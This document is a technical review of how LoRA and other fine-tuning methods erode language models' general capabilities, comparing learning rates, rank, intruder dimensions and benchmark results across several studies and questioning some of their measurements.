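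The next stage of the study retrained the five passing configurations with the larger model's reasoning in front of each label, using six different balances between the reasoning and the label in the loss. Only two of the thirty configurations passed, but the failures were slight. IFEval scores ranged from 0.822 to 0.850 and averaged about 0.835, less than one point below the base model.

Selecting by target score would have lost little capability here, though whether the selected model passed the test depends on which score the developer used. Among these thirty models and the original five, the one with the highest accuracy on written labels (0.820) scored 0.826 on IFEval and failed. The one with the lowest negative log-likelihood for the correct label was among the original five, and it passed. When all the candidates come from gentle training recipes, none is badly damaged, so a developer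 who ignores retention cannot select a badly damaged model.

### A fortyfold difference in step size

O'Neill and colleagues found large losses when they used LoRA on Qwen3-8B. Ashkboos and colleagues used the same model with very different training settings and found almost no losses in the configurations they kept. The quantity αη/r, where η is the learning rate, roughly measures how far each training step moves the adapted weights.

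| | O'Neill and colleagues, default | Ashkboos and colleagues, three of the five passing configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| α | 32 | 8 |
| Rank r | 64 | 32 |
| Effective step size αη/r | 5×10⁻⁴ | 1.25×10⁻⁵ |
| Examples per step | 8–64 | 256 |
| Training examples | 5,000–15,000 | 200,000 |
| Epochs | 1–8 | 1 |
| Average answer | 167–3,019 tokens, depending on the task | An event label |

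The effective step size differs by a factor of 40, and by a factor of 20 for the other two passing configurations. These comparisons are approximate because a higher-rank adapter also combines changes from more directions.

The number of steps doesn't offset the difference. With 8 examples per step, one epoch on 5,000 examples takes 625 steps, while Ashkboos and colleagues trained for 781 steps. Eight epochs would take 5,000 steps, at the larger step size.

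But nearly everything else differs too. Choosing one of 35 labels for a headline requires less new behaviour than writing documentation. A step based on 256 examples follows a less noisy gradient than one based on 8, and a model that sees 200,000 different examples once has less chance to memorise them. The short answers may also matter, since they give the model very little text to imitate. The runs with reasoning weaken this explanation, because the reasoning averaged 474 tokens and IFEval scores still fell very little. However, the reasoning came from a larger Qwen model, so it may have resembled what the smaller one would have written.

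Scoring some existing adapters on IFEval could help separate these explanations. O'Neill and colleagues trained adapters on the customers' tasks at learning rates as low as 3×10⁻⁵. That rate gives an effective step size of 1.5×10⁻⁵, close to the one Ashkboos and colleagues used. O'Neill and colleagues report these models' target scores but not their IFEval scores. If IFEval stayed near 0.78, the learning rate would be the most likely cause of the difference between the two studies.

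### Changing the learning rate alone

In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learning rates by fine-tuning three instruction-following models on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. They picked each checkpoint by its score on the medical task, then tested it on IFEval, school mathematics and programming. The table gives the results for full fine-tuning.

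| Model | Medical score, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical score, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | General score, rate 10⁻⁶ | General score, rate 5×10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

With Gemma, the lower rate was better on both measures. With the Qwen models, the higher rate scored 5.1 and 3.0 points higher on medical calculations but 28.7 and 24.1 points lower on the general tests. A developer who selected the learning rate by medical score would have chosen the higher rate for both Qwen models. Lin and colleagues describe the medical results as comparable, which is fair for Gemma but understates the difference for Qwen2.5-3B. They acknowledge that low rates sometimes do noticeably worse on the target task and do not always eliminate the general loss.

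These results don't apply directly to LoRA. Lin and colleagues tried it at the same two learning rates, and it averaged only 18.1% and 26.6% on the medical task, compared with 53.4% and 55.8% for full fine-tuning. Since O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about 33 times higher, those adapters had probably learned very little. One of the comparisons also looks wrong, because Gemma with LoRA had exactly the same general score, 12.4%, at both rates. An adapter that had barely learned anything should not have lowered the score that far, so the evaluation may be faulty.

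Lin and colleagues' other dataset, which is relevant to the financial headlines, contains 49,000 pairs of shopping queries and products, and the model has to label how well each pair matches. When the training answers included reasoning, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the better balance between target and general scores. When the answers contained only the label, 5×10⁻⁶ did about as well. Lin and colleagues attribute this to label-only answers having fewer tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, since those tokens cause the largest updates. So label-only training may have limited the loss of general capability in the study by Ashkboos and colleagues, in addition to the low learning rate.

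The theory for why smaller steps help is less complete than the experiments. For a fixed improvement Δ on the target, Lin and colleagues derive a limit of the form

rise in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step in the model's output probabilities and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A smaller λ lowers the limit, but the first term remains however small the steps are. An upper limit also doesn't determine the actual loss. In the example with two weights, every learning rate low enough for gradient descent to settle leads to the same point, (0.5, 0.5), and the same general loss. A lower rate helps there only if training stops before reaching that point. Real models are more complicated, and a low rate may also lead them to a different solution.

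Gentler training loses much of the improvement on the target task when that task requires a lot of new knowledge. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught models facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 53.5% to 83.5% and lowered its average score on four general tests by 9.6 points. A small fixed learning rate reduced the drop on the general tests to 1.5 points, but accuracy reached only 65.8%, which gave up more than half of the improvement. For Llama-3-8B, the small rate reduced the drop on the general tests from 9.0 points to 1.4, but final accuracy was 69.5% instead of 83.3%.

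When Prashant and colleagues chose LoRA's settings and checkpoint by target accuracy, IFEval scores fell substantially on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA reached 82.3% target accuracy, almost as high as full fine-tuning, and its IFEval score fell by 9.1 points, compared with 9.4 for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B, LoRA reached 82.0%, and its IFEval score fell by 15.7 points, compared with 21.7 for full fine-tuning.

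### Changing the learning rate during training

Prashant and colleagues then varied the learning rate within a run. The gradient of the loss depends on the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answers. From this they show that, under some smoothness conditions, the gradient's length is at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss on the current batch. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the weights by at most a constant times η√L. Small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the model's predictions on other text, so the general loss can rise in one step by at most a constant times η√L, plus a smaller term in η²L.

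The danger is greatest early in training, when the loss is high. Their schedule, FINCH, keeps the limit constant by setting

η = κ/√L,

where κ is a constant that the developer tunes. In practice they use a running average of L and cap the rate at 5×10⁻⁵. If the average loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. The derivation covers plain gradient descent, whereas they trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that a longer gradient does not necessarily produce a larger step. The support for FINCH therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

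FINCH raises the learning rate as the model learns, which seems at odds with the run in which O'Neill and colleagues preserved more instruction following by letting the rate decay. But the cap kept FINCH's rate far below the default of 10⁻³ that O'Neill and colleagues used for LoRA, and their run repeated the same 5,000 examples eight times. A high rate may do harm at the start because the loss is large, and at the end because the weights keep moving after the model has learned the task.

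On the invented authors, FINCH brought Qwen3-4B to 83.3% accuracy, and its average on the four general tests rose by 0.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5%, but the general average fell by 9.6 points. Adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values also gave 83.5%, and the general average fell by 5.4 points. A developer who ranked the three models by target accuracy would have put FINCH last.

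## How a low-rank update changes answers to unrelated inputs

A low learning rate limits how far an adapter moves the model, but it doesn't explain why an adapter trained only on support tickets would change the model's answer to a request for a Spanish summary.

### What one layer adds

The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output for every input x, whether or not x came from a ticket. Each of the r entries in Ax is the dot product of x with one row of A, so the output for an unrelated input shifts in proportion to that input's component along those rows. The shift is guaranteed to be zero only if x is orthogonal to every row of A.

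Suppose a rank-1 update has two-dimensional inputs and α/r = 1. Every ticket reaches the layer as (1, 0), and an unrelated request reaches it as (0.6, 0.8). If A = (1, 0), then Ax is 1 for the ticket and 0.6 for the request, so the request gets 60% of the ticket's shift. If A = (0.8, −0.6), then Ax is 0.8 for the ticket and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the request. Multiplying B by 1.25 then restores the full shift on tickets, and the request still gets none.

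### Why training doesn't find the harmless adapter

Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive the gradients of the two matrices, which for a single input x are:

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

gradient for B = (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ

The gradient for A is a column of r numbers times the row xᵀ, so every row of A moves along the target input. In the example that input is always (1, 0), so training changes the first entry of A and leaves the second at its random starting value. In the harmless adapter, the second entry is −0.75 times the first, but training on the tickets does not push A towards that ratio.

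The table compares adapters that shift the output for tickets by the same amount. In the last two rows, the second entry of A is left over from random initialization.

| A | Size of B | Shift on tickets | Shift on the unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| (1, −0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |

Weight decay, which shrinks all trained weights slightly at each step, would slowly remove the leftover entry, but this would reduce the shift on the request only to 0.60. Real tickets also produce many different input vectors, so training can adjust A in more than one direction, but it does so without measuring the harm to answers on other text.

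In practice, training seems to leave most of A as it was initialised. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on classification and on summarisation. The input directions that A responds to changed very little during training, while B changed a lot. Two adapters trained on the same task from different random seeds had dissimilar A matrices.

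The random start can also disturb an input that has no overlap with the target. B is zero at first, so the first step changes only B. With learning rate η and starting matrix A₀, the change to the weights is

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −η g xᵀ

LoRA: ΔW = −η (α/r)² g xᵀA₀ᵀA₀

The full fine-tuning step shifts the output on an unrelated input u in proportion to xᵀu, which is zero if x and u are at right angles. The LoRA step shifts it in proportion to (A₀x)ᵀ(A₀u), the dot product of two lists of r numbers, which is rarely zero even then. If the entries of A₀ are drawn independently from a normal distribution and the two inputs have the same length, the shift on u is typically about 1/√r of the shift on x, or 25% at rank 16 and 12.5% at rank 64. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) derives the same factor A₀ᵀA₀ for later steps, as long as the learning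 rate is small.

Real inputs to a layer probably overlap much more than this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained rank-8 adapters for 18 language models on 17 tasks and compared the hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers, with and without the adapter. The adapters shifted the hidden states of held-out inputs from the same task in nearly the same direction. The average cosine between an input's shift and the mean shift was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical directions. Even adapters with random weights gave 0.84, which suggests that the hidden states share a large component.

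Gröger and colleagues then replaced the adapter with one trained vector per layer, which the model adds to every input. Accuracy averaged 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models, so most of what LoRA learned on these tasks didn't require it to distinguish between inputs. Unrelated inputs also receive these vectors at full strength. A LoRA adapter should shift their hidden states in much the same way if those states share the common part, but this is an inference, because the cosines come from task inputs. Equal shifts may also do unequal harm, since later layers process them together with the rest of the input.

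### Small rank, large change

With a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 columns, the input can vary in at least 4,080 independent directions without changing what the adapter adds to the output. Changes in the remaining directions can shift the output by any amount. Multiplying the adapter matrix B by ten makes every shift ten times larger but leaves the rank at 16.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, did this to finished adapters and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The rank and the directions are the same within each row below.

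| Adapter | Half strength | As trained | Double | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions, rank 16 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

With the adapters at four times their strength, the first model could hardly predict English, while the second lost little of that ability. The two adapters differ in base model, data and rank, so comparing the rows doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

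The change also builds up from layer to layer. The expression (α/r)BAx assumes that the layer receives the same x as in the base model, but, as *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) points out, earlier adapted layers may already have altered it. If the input has moved by δ, the layer's output moves by

ΔWx + Wδ + ΔWδ

The middle term comes from the frozen weights, which carry the earlier disturbance forward. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector. If each of 32 layers shifts that vector by 2% of its length, the total shift is 64% when the shifts all point the same way, but only about 11% when their directions are random, because random shifts partly cancel.

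### Intruder dimensions

The effect of an update depends partly on its size relative to the existing weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction (its singular directions) with a given strength (its singular value). Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the output directions of the base matrix. They define an intruder dimension as a strong direction in the fine-tuned matrix that pretraining did not produce, meaning that its cosine similarity with every base direction is below a threshold ε.

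"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" examined RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on six tasks, and Llama models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, code and instructions. LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama 2, while full fine-tuning almost never did. LoRA also produced none on mathematics at rank 2048.

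When RoBERTa models were trained to about the same target accuracy, LoRA raised the loss on pretraining text less than full fine-tuning did on every task. Matching the accuracy matters because the LoRA models of Biderman and colleagues had often learned less of the target task, which could have explained why they forgot less. But LoRA's advantage depended on the learning rate, which Shuttleworth and colleagues varied for rank-8 LoRA on a task about whether one sentence implies another. Higher rates led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the pretraining loss was 0.971, while target accuracy had no clear relation to either. In Llama 2, the correlation between intruders and forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

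The effect of α was less intuitive. The study compared α = 2r with a fixed α of 8, which at rank 64 multiplies BA by 1/8 instead of 2. Target accuracy was similar, but the models with α = 8 had more intruder dimensions at high ranks and forgot more. The study's main runs kept α times the learning rate constant across ranks. If these runs did too, the rank-64 model with α = 8 had 16 times the learning rate of the one with α = 2r, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of α.

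To test for causation, they took fine-tuned models and multiplied the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ below 1. The table shows percentage changes relative to the unaltered fine-tuned model. Forgetting is the increase in pretraining loss caused by fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Rank | λ | Target accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
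| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | 0.5 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

Weakening an intruder always reduced forgetting, and weakening it moderately usually reduced accuracy only slightly. In RoBERTa, weakening a neighbouring direction from pretraining increased forgetting, so weakening a strong direction doesn't always help. However, an intruder is a large part of the update, so weakening it also moves the weights back towards the base model, which could itself explain the reduced forgetting. Shrinking the whole adapter by an equal amount would have been a useful comparison.

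Xie and Alanwar tested whether an update's position matters separately from its size. For each layer, they calculated from the base weights alone how strong an update's largest component must be to appear as a new leading direction. They then strengthened an adapter either only in layers above this threshold or only in layers below it, keeping the total size of the update equal. On Mistral-7B, with the adapter at double strength, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. On Qwen and Llama, the increase was only about 1.5 times larger in the first case. These results show that position matters, but the huge difference may be peculiar to Mistral.

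The same threshold helps explain the effect of the learning rate. A rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics pushed 91% of Mistral's adapted matrices past the point where intruders appear, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 4.71. Halving the learning rate cut the share of matrices to 27% and the perplexity increase to 1.12, and raised accuracy on mathematics from 64.6% to 68.8%. Qwen2.5-7B had far fewer intruders to begin with, and halving the rate reduced its perplexity increase from 0.35 to 0.14.

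Their formula put the threshold within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of cases across 18 adapters, most of them for models with about 7 billion parameters. Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers scored 83%, so the formula's result is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence is that the median threshold predicted how much an adapter could be strengthened before perplexity reached 1.5 times its base value, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 16 adapters.

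Intruder dimensions can't explain all forgetting. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spreads its update over hundreds of directions, so even the largest component stays more than 100 times below the threshold for an intruder dimension to appear. Yet fully fine-tuned models also forget, and at equal accuracy, a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa forgot more than one tuned with LoRA.

### Does a lower rank protect the model?

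Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that forgetting depends on the angle between two tasks and hardly at all on rank. Each task has a gradient subspace, the set of directions in which its training examples push the weights. If θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces of an old task and a new one, the law is

F = p(1 − cos²θ) + q

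where F is the forgetting of the old task and p and q are fitted constants. Steele writes p as α, but it is unrelated to LoRA's scale.

In synthetic tests, which used artificial gradient matrices with a chosen angle between them, the correlation between 1 − cos²θ and forgetting was 0.994. Forgetting varied by only 0.8% between ranks 1 and 32, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The fit was much weaker on real tasks:

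| | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Variation across ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image-classification tasks, ViT-Base | 8.6% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 18.5% |
| Five language tasks, RoBERTa-base | 8.8% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 9.9% |

Steele calls these results approximately independent of rank, but on images, forgetting was over 50% higher at rank 8 than at rank 4. Three ranks and a few random seeds are too few to rule out a moderate effect of rank.

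The sign of the law is also puzzling. The fitted p is positive, so forgetting increases as the tasks become less alike, whereas in the rank-one example more overlap meant more disturbance. Steele's derivation starts from a term proportional to cos θ, which shrinks as the tasks separate, and the step to 1 − cos²θ does not follow from the stated assumptions. Steele attributes the positive sign to other properties that made the more distant tasks in these tests easier to forget. On the image tasks, the simple correlation between 1 − cos²θ and forgetting was −0.507, the opposite of what the law predicts, although an analysis by layer gave 0.525. The law is best treated as a pattern in small experiments, none of which used a large language model. They measured the loss of a previously fine-tuned task, not of abilities from pretraining.

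A different theory predicts that rank does matter. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how a two-layer network with random inputs learns one task through full training and then a second through LoRA. Raising the rank helped with the second task only until the adapter had as many directions as that task required, but forgetting of the first task kept growing beyond that point. Small image classifiers showed the same general behaviour. If this carries over to language models, a rank higher than the target task needs would increase forgetting without improving performance on the target task.

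### How depth turns a small change into a large one

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) analyse how an adapter's effect builds up across layers. They model tokens as particles that attract one another through attention, with depth representing time. In the base model, the tokens settle into clusters. An adapter can move those clusters, and the distance they move serves as a proxy for forgetting. To make the analysis tractable, they assume a single attention head with the same weights in every layer and leave out the feed-forward blocks, which make up much of a real transformer.

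The first threshold concerns the size of the update. Suppose that each of L layers has its own random adapter of size s and contributes 1/L of the total movement. The pushes are independent, so together they amount to about s/√L. They fade away in a deep model unless s grows as fast as √L: with 100 layers, each adapter would need a size of about 10 to produce a total push of about 1. At that critical size, each token's average squared distance from its original cluster is roughly

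Σᵢ κ / (2(λ₁ − λᵢ) + dκ), summed over i = 2 to d

where κ measures the strength of the random updates, d is the length of a token's vector, and λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of the value matrix, which determines what tokens pass to one another. Tokens drift furthest in directions whose eigenvalue is close to the largest one.

The second threshold concerns depth. When the adapter is the same in every layer, its effects on the tokens accumulate. If the change is small enough, the tokens stay near their original clusters for some number of layers. But if the altered value matrix also has an unstable direction, some tokens leave those clusters after a finite number of layers, however small the change. Koubbi and colleagues illustrate this with 20 tokens in two dimensions and a change of 0.01 to one entry of the value matrix.

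The experiments tested these ideas on one language model, Qwen3 0.6B. Adding random low-rank matrices to its weights sharply raised the loss on general text once the update exceeded a certain size, which was about the same for every rank from 4 to 256. With trained adapters, however, rank did affect the loss, which the theory doesn't explain. The first layer at which the hidden states had moved by more than 20% averaged about layer 28 early in training and about layer 16 by the end. Layer 28 is the last layer and also the value assigned when no layer has moved that far. The shift to earlier layers fits the theory, but it's weak evidence for a threshold because almost any account in which disturbances accumulate would predict the same.

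Trained adapters may behave differently from random ones partly because of the input directions they read. Koubbi and colleagues found that trained updates read the strongest input direction of the base value matrix more than chance would predict, and that at ranks 8 and 32 this tendency grew during training. This is compatible with the discovery of intruder dimensions, which are nearly absent from the base weights, because intruders are output directions. An adapter can read an input direction that the base model already uses heavily and write the result in a new output direction, which would disturb the model's responses to many unrelated inputs.

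It is less clear which side a developer should constrain. Some methods, such as *OPLoRA* (2025), keep the update away from the strongest directions of W. When Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates for Qwen, those aligned with the strongest directions created no intruders at any strength, while concentrated updates in random directions created them in every layer tested. Avoiding the strongest directions could therefore protect what the base model relies on most but still allow intruders to form.

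## Losses in text prediction, knowledge and reasoning

Later studies of forgetting under LoRA usually cite a 2024 comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning by Biderman and colleagues. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. In each domain, they trained on either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text (Python files or mathematical web pages) or a much smaller set of question-answer pairs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method so that neither was held back by a rate suited to the other.

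### What LoRA kept on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it picks which of two things a pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In all three, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so it doesn't write any text. Guessing would give an average of about 0.33.

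| Training data | LoRA rank | Score with LoRA | Score with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | 256 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Programming questions and answers | 64 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Mathematical web pages | 256 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 256 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The gap was largest for the programming questions, where full fine-tuning left the model only 0.08 above guessing. On mathematics, a rank-256 adapter caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Forgetting generally increased with rank and training length. It was mildest on the mathematical web pages, which are mostly ordinary English sentences.

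After training on the programming questions, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning partly because it learned less. After four epochs, the rank-64 adapter solved 41.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. But a rank-256 adapter reached 49.8% and still forgot less than full fine-tuning. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better, so Biderman and colleagues found it hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally in how much they forget for what they learn.

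### From "forgets less" to "does not forget"

All of these models started from the same base, so the table allows a rough estimate of how far they fell from it, although comparing two fine-tuned models doesn't measure that loss directly. The rank-256 adapter for mathematical web pages scored 0.616, and the rank-64 adapter for programming questions scored 0.509. Unless training on the web pages improved the base model's score, the programming adapter scored at least 0.107 below the base model, which is more than the 0.095 by which it beat full fine-tuning.

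LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning and still lose far too much capability, especially when full fine-tuning has nearly destroyed the model. Developers can easily mistake "LoRA forgets less" for "LoRA is safe". Those who use LoRA to save memory never train a fully fine-tuned version, so they have no measured loss to compare against, and because LoRA freezes the original weights, it is easy to assume that the loss is small. Ashkboos and colleagues explicitly warn against treating LoRA as a "capability-preserving baseline".

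Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) write in the main text of *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that their LoRA models retain general language modelling ability, in line with the finding of Biderman and colleagues. They note in the appendix that the smaller Pythia models are an exception. For the smallest of these, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 23.5 to over 1,000.

### Ten methods on the same data

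For PEFT-Arena, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using ten parameter-efficient methods and full fine-tuning. Training ran for four epochs on either 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical ones. The mathematics score averages results on three problem sets, and the medical score averages results on eleven. The general score averages results on IFEval, the factual questions of Natural Questions and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

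Several of the methods are variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts from the strongest components of each weight matrix, MiLoRA starts from the weakest, and KeepLoRA keeps the update away from the strongest directions. AdaLoRA moves rank between layers during training, and MiSS replaces LoRA's two small matrices with one. VeRA trains only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices. Orthogonal fine-tuning applies each rotation to a block of dimensions, and larger blocks have more trainable parameters.

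The table shows changes for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points from the base model.

| Method | Trained parameters | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | +15.33 | −12.74 | +7.27 | −12.56 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.17 | −7.75 | +1.55 | −10.91 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | 21.6 million | +7.03 | −6.72 | +1.69 | −10.91 |
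| MiLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.30 | −9.35 | +0.48 | −11.09 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +5.23 | −3.22 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +9.23 | −22.19 | −20.19 | −28.92 |
| AdaLoRA, rank 8 | 30.3 million | +5.13 | −11.56 | −1.13 | −9.63 |
| MiSS, rank 64 | 89.0 million | +11.63 | −14.20 | +5.54 | −14.25 |
| Orthogonal, block 32 | 17.6 million | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.27 | −4.57 |
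| VeRA, rank 256 | 1.4 million | +4.13 | +0.28 | −17.85 | +0.04 |
| IA³ | 1.8 million | −0.17 | −2.26 | −16.28 | +1.28 |

The number of trained parameters doesn't determine the loss. LoRA, MiLoRA, KeepLoRA and PiSSA trained the same number, yet after fine-tuning on mathematics, their losses in general ability ranged from 3.22 to 22.19 points. VeRA and IA³ trained far fewer parameters and preserved general ability well, but the models learned little mathematics and did very badly on medicine. Target-domain validation would have revealed the medical failures.

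The medical results for LoRA are more worrying for someone who tests only the target domain. At rank 8, the model gained 1.55 points on medicine, which might well justify deploying it, but lost 10.91 points on the general tests.

Orthogonal fine-tuning with block size 32 had the best balance in this comparison. The method's general loss after mathematics training was 4.39 points with block size 16 and 11.00 with block size 64, so the loss doesn't follow a simple trend with block size. Most of the difference between block sizes 32 and 64 came from Natural Questions, where they scored 24.74% and 2.80%, respectively. Each setting was run only once, so the success of block size 32 may be partly luck.

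On Llama, the rank-8 LoRA adapter lowered the general score by 16.46 points, but it also scored below the base model on mathematics, so the loss wasn't silent. Full fine-tuning caused a silent loss, raising mathematics from 27.80% to 33.90% while lowering the general score by 13.20 points. Orthogonal fine-tuning with block 32 raised mathematics to 30.60% and lowered the general score by 12.30 points, so the large lead it had over full fine-tuning on Qwen nearly disappeared on Llama.

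Llama's baseline is also somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues list two sets of general scores for the model before fine-tuning, with averages of 53.03% and 56.76%. The averages differ mainly because the BIG-Bench Hard score is 49.75% in one set and 59.28% in the other. Their main results use the lower average as the baseline. The losses on Llama are much larger than this 3.73-point gap, but differences of two or three points between methods are within it.

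### Facts, reasoning and rank

The average also hides which abilities fell. These are Qwen's scores after LoRA training on mathematics:

| Model | IFEval | Natural Questions | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.32% | 26.40% | 69.18% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 38.13% | 19.39% | 67.47% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 34.53% | 16.70% | 66.43% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 34.41% | 3.80% | 66.52% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 35.01% | 13.80% | 65.81% |

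Reasoning held up fairly well at every rank. Scores on factual questions fell much further, and unevenly across ranks. The rank 16 adapter looks worse than the rank 32 adapter mostly because of its very low factual score, so this table is not good evidence that rank 16 is unusually dangerous.

Llama showed the opposite pattern. After rank-8 LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics, its score fell from 49.75% to 20.02% on BIG-Bench Hard, but only from 31.75% to 26.62% on Natural Questions. So fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't always spare reasoning while damaging factual recall.

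*How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at a range of ranks, using question-answering datasets that test reasoning and recall, both inside and outside the training domain. LoRA was competitive with full fine-tuning and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning tasks at certain ranks. Forgetting was task-specific, so a rank that works well for one set of questions may work poorly for another.

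### Lost ability or unfinished answers?

Huang and colleagues trained their models on answers of up to 8,192 tokens and allowed the same length when testing mathematics, so the 1,024-token limit on the general tests may have cut off responses before they reached the correct answer.

Their additional tests on Llama give strong evidence that something of this kind happened. After rank-8 LoRA training on mathematics, Llama scored 12.23% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options, so even a model that had forgotten everything should get about half right by guessing. If at least half of Llama's usable answers were correct, then between 76% and 88% of all its answers were unusable. They may have been cut off, or the scoring program may have failed to find the chosen option in them.

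Cut-off answers don't seem to explain everything. The same adapter scored 73.54% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, so most of its solutions must have fitted within the 1,024-token limit, if that limit applied here too. A rank-8 adapter that Huang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored only slightly higher on GSM8K, at 77.71%, but on WinoGrande it scored 55.72% and the first adapter scored 12.23%. The first adapter more likely did badly on WinoGrande because it had stopped giving its choice in the expected form.

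For Qwen, the limit probably had little effect on BIG-Bench Hard. These tasks often need several steps of reasoning, so long-winded answers should have hurt the score badly, yet it fell by only 2.75 points at rank 8. Natural Questions is harder to judge, because a model that starts a long explanation where a name or date would do may reach the limit before it gives the answer. If the limit caused the whole fall on Natural Questions, the loss in Qwen's general average would shrink from 7.75 points to about 4.5. The limit could have lowered the IFEval score too, so the true loss could be smaller still.

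Huang and colleagues could settle this by repeating the general tests with an 8,192-token limit and counting the answers that reach it or contain no readable choice. Until someone does, their general scores are good evidence that the models became less useful under those test conditions, but weaker evidence that the weights lost knowledge or reasoning. The multiple-choice scores of Biderman and colleagues don't have this problem, because the model didn't have to write out an answer, and LoRA training on the programming questions still seems to have lowered those scores by more than ten points.

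### Changes inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for damage in the models' activations, the vectors they compute as they process text. They ran the same general examples through the base model and each fine-tuned model and collected the outputs of four modules in each of two layers. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a program can read the final answer.

Let X₀ be a matrix containing the base model's activations, with one row for each vector, and X₁ the corresponding matrix for the fine-tuned model. After centring both, the Procrustes residual is

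d = min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections R. If fine-tuning turned every vector through the same angle, each vector might move a long way, but R could undo the turn and the residual would be zero. If it made two very different vectors nearly identical, no rotation could separate them again. The residual therefore measures changes in how the examples relate to one another, and ignores movement that they all share.

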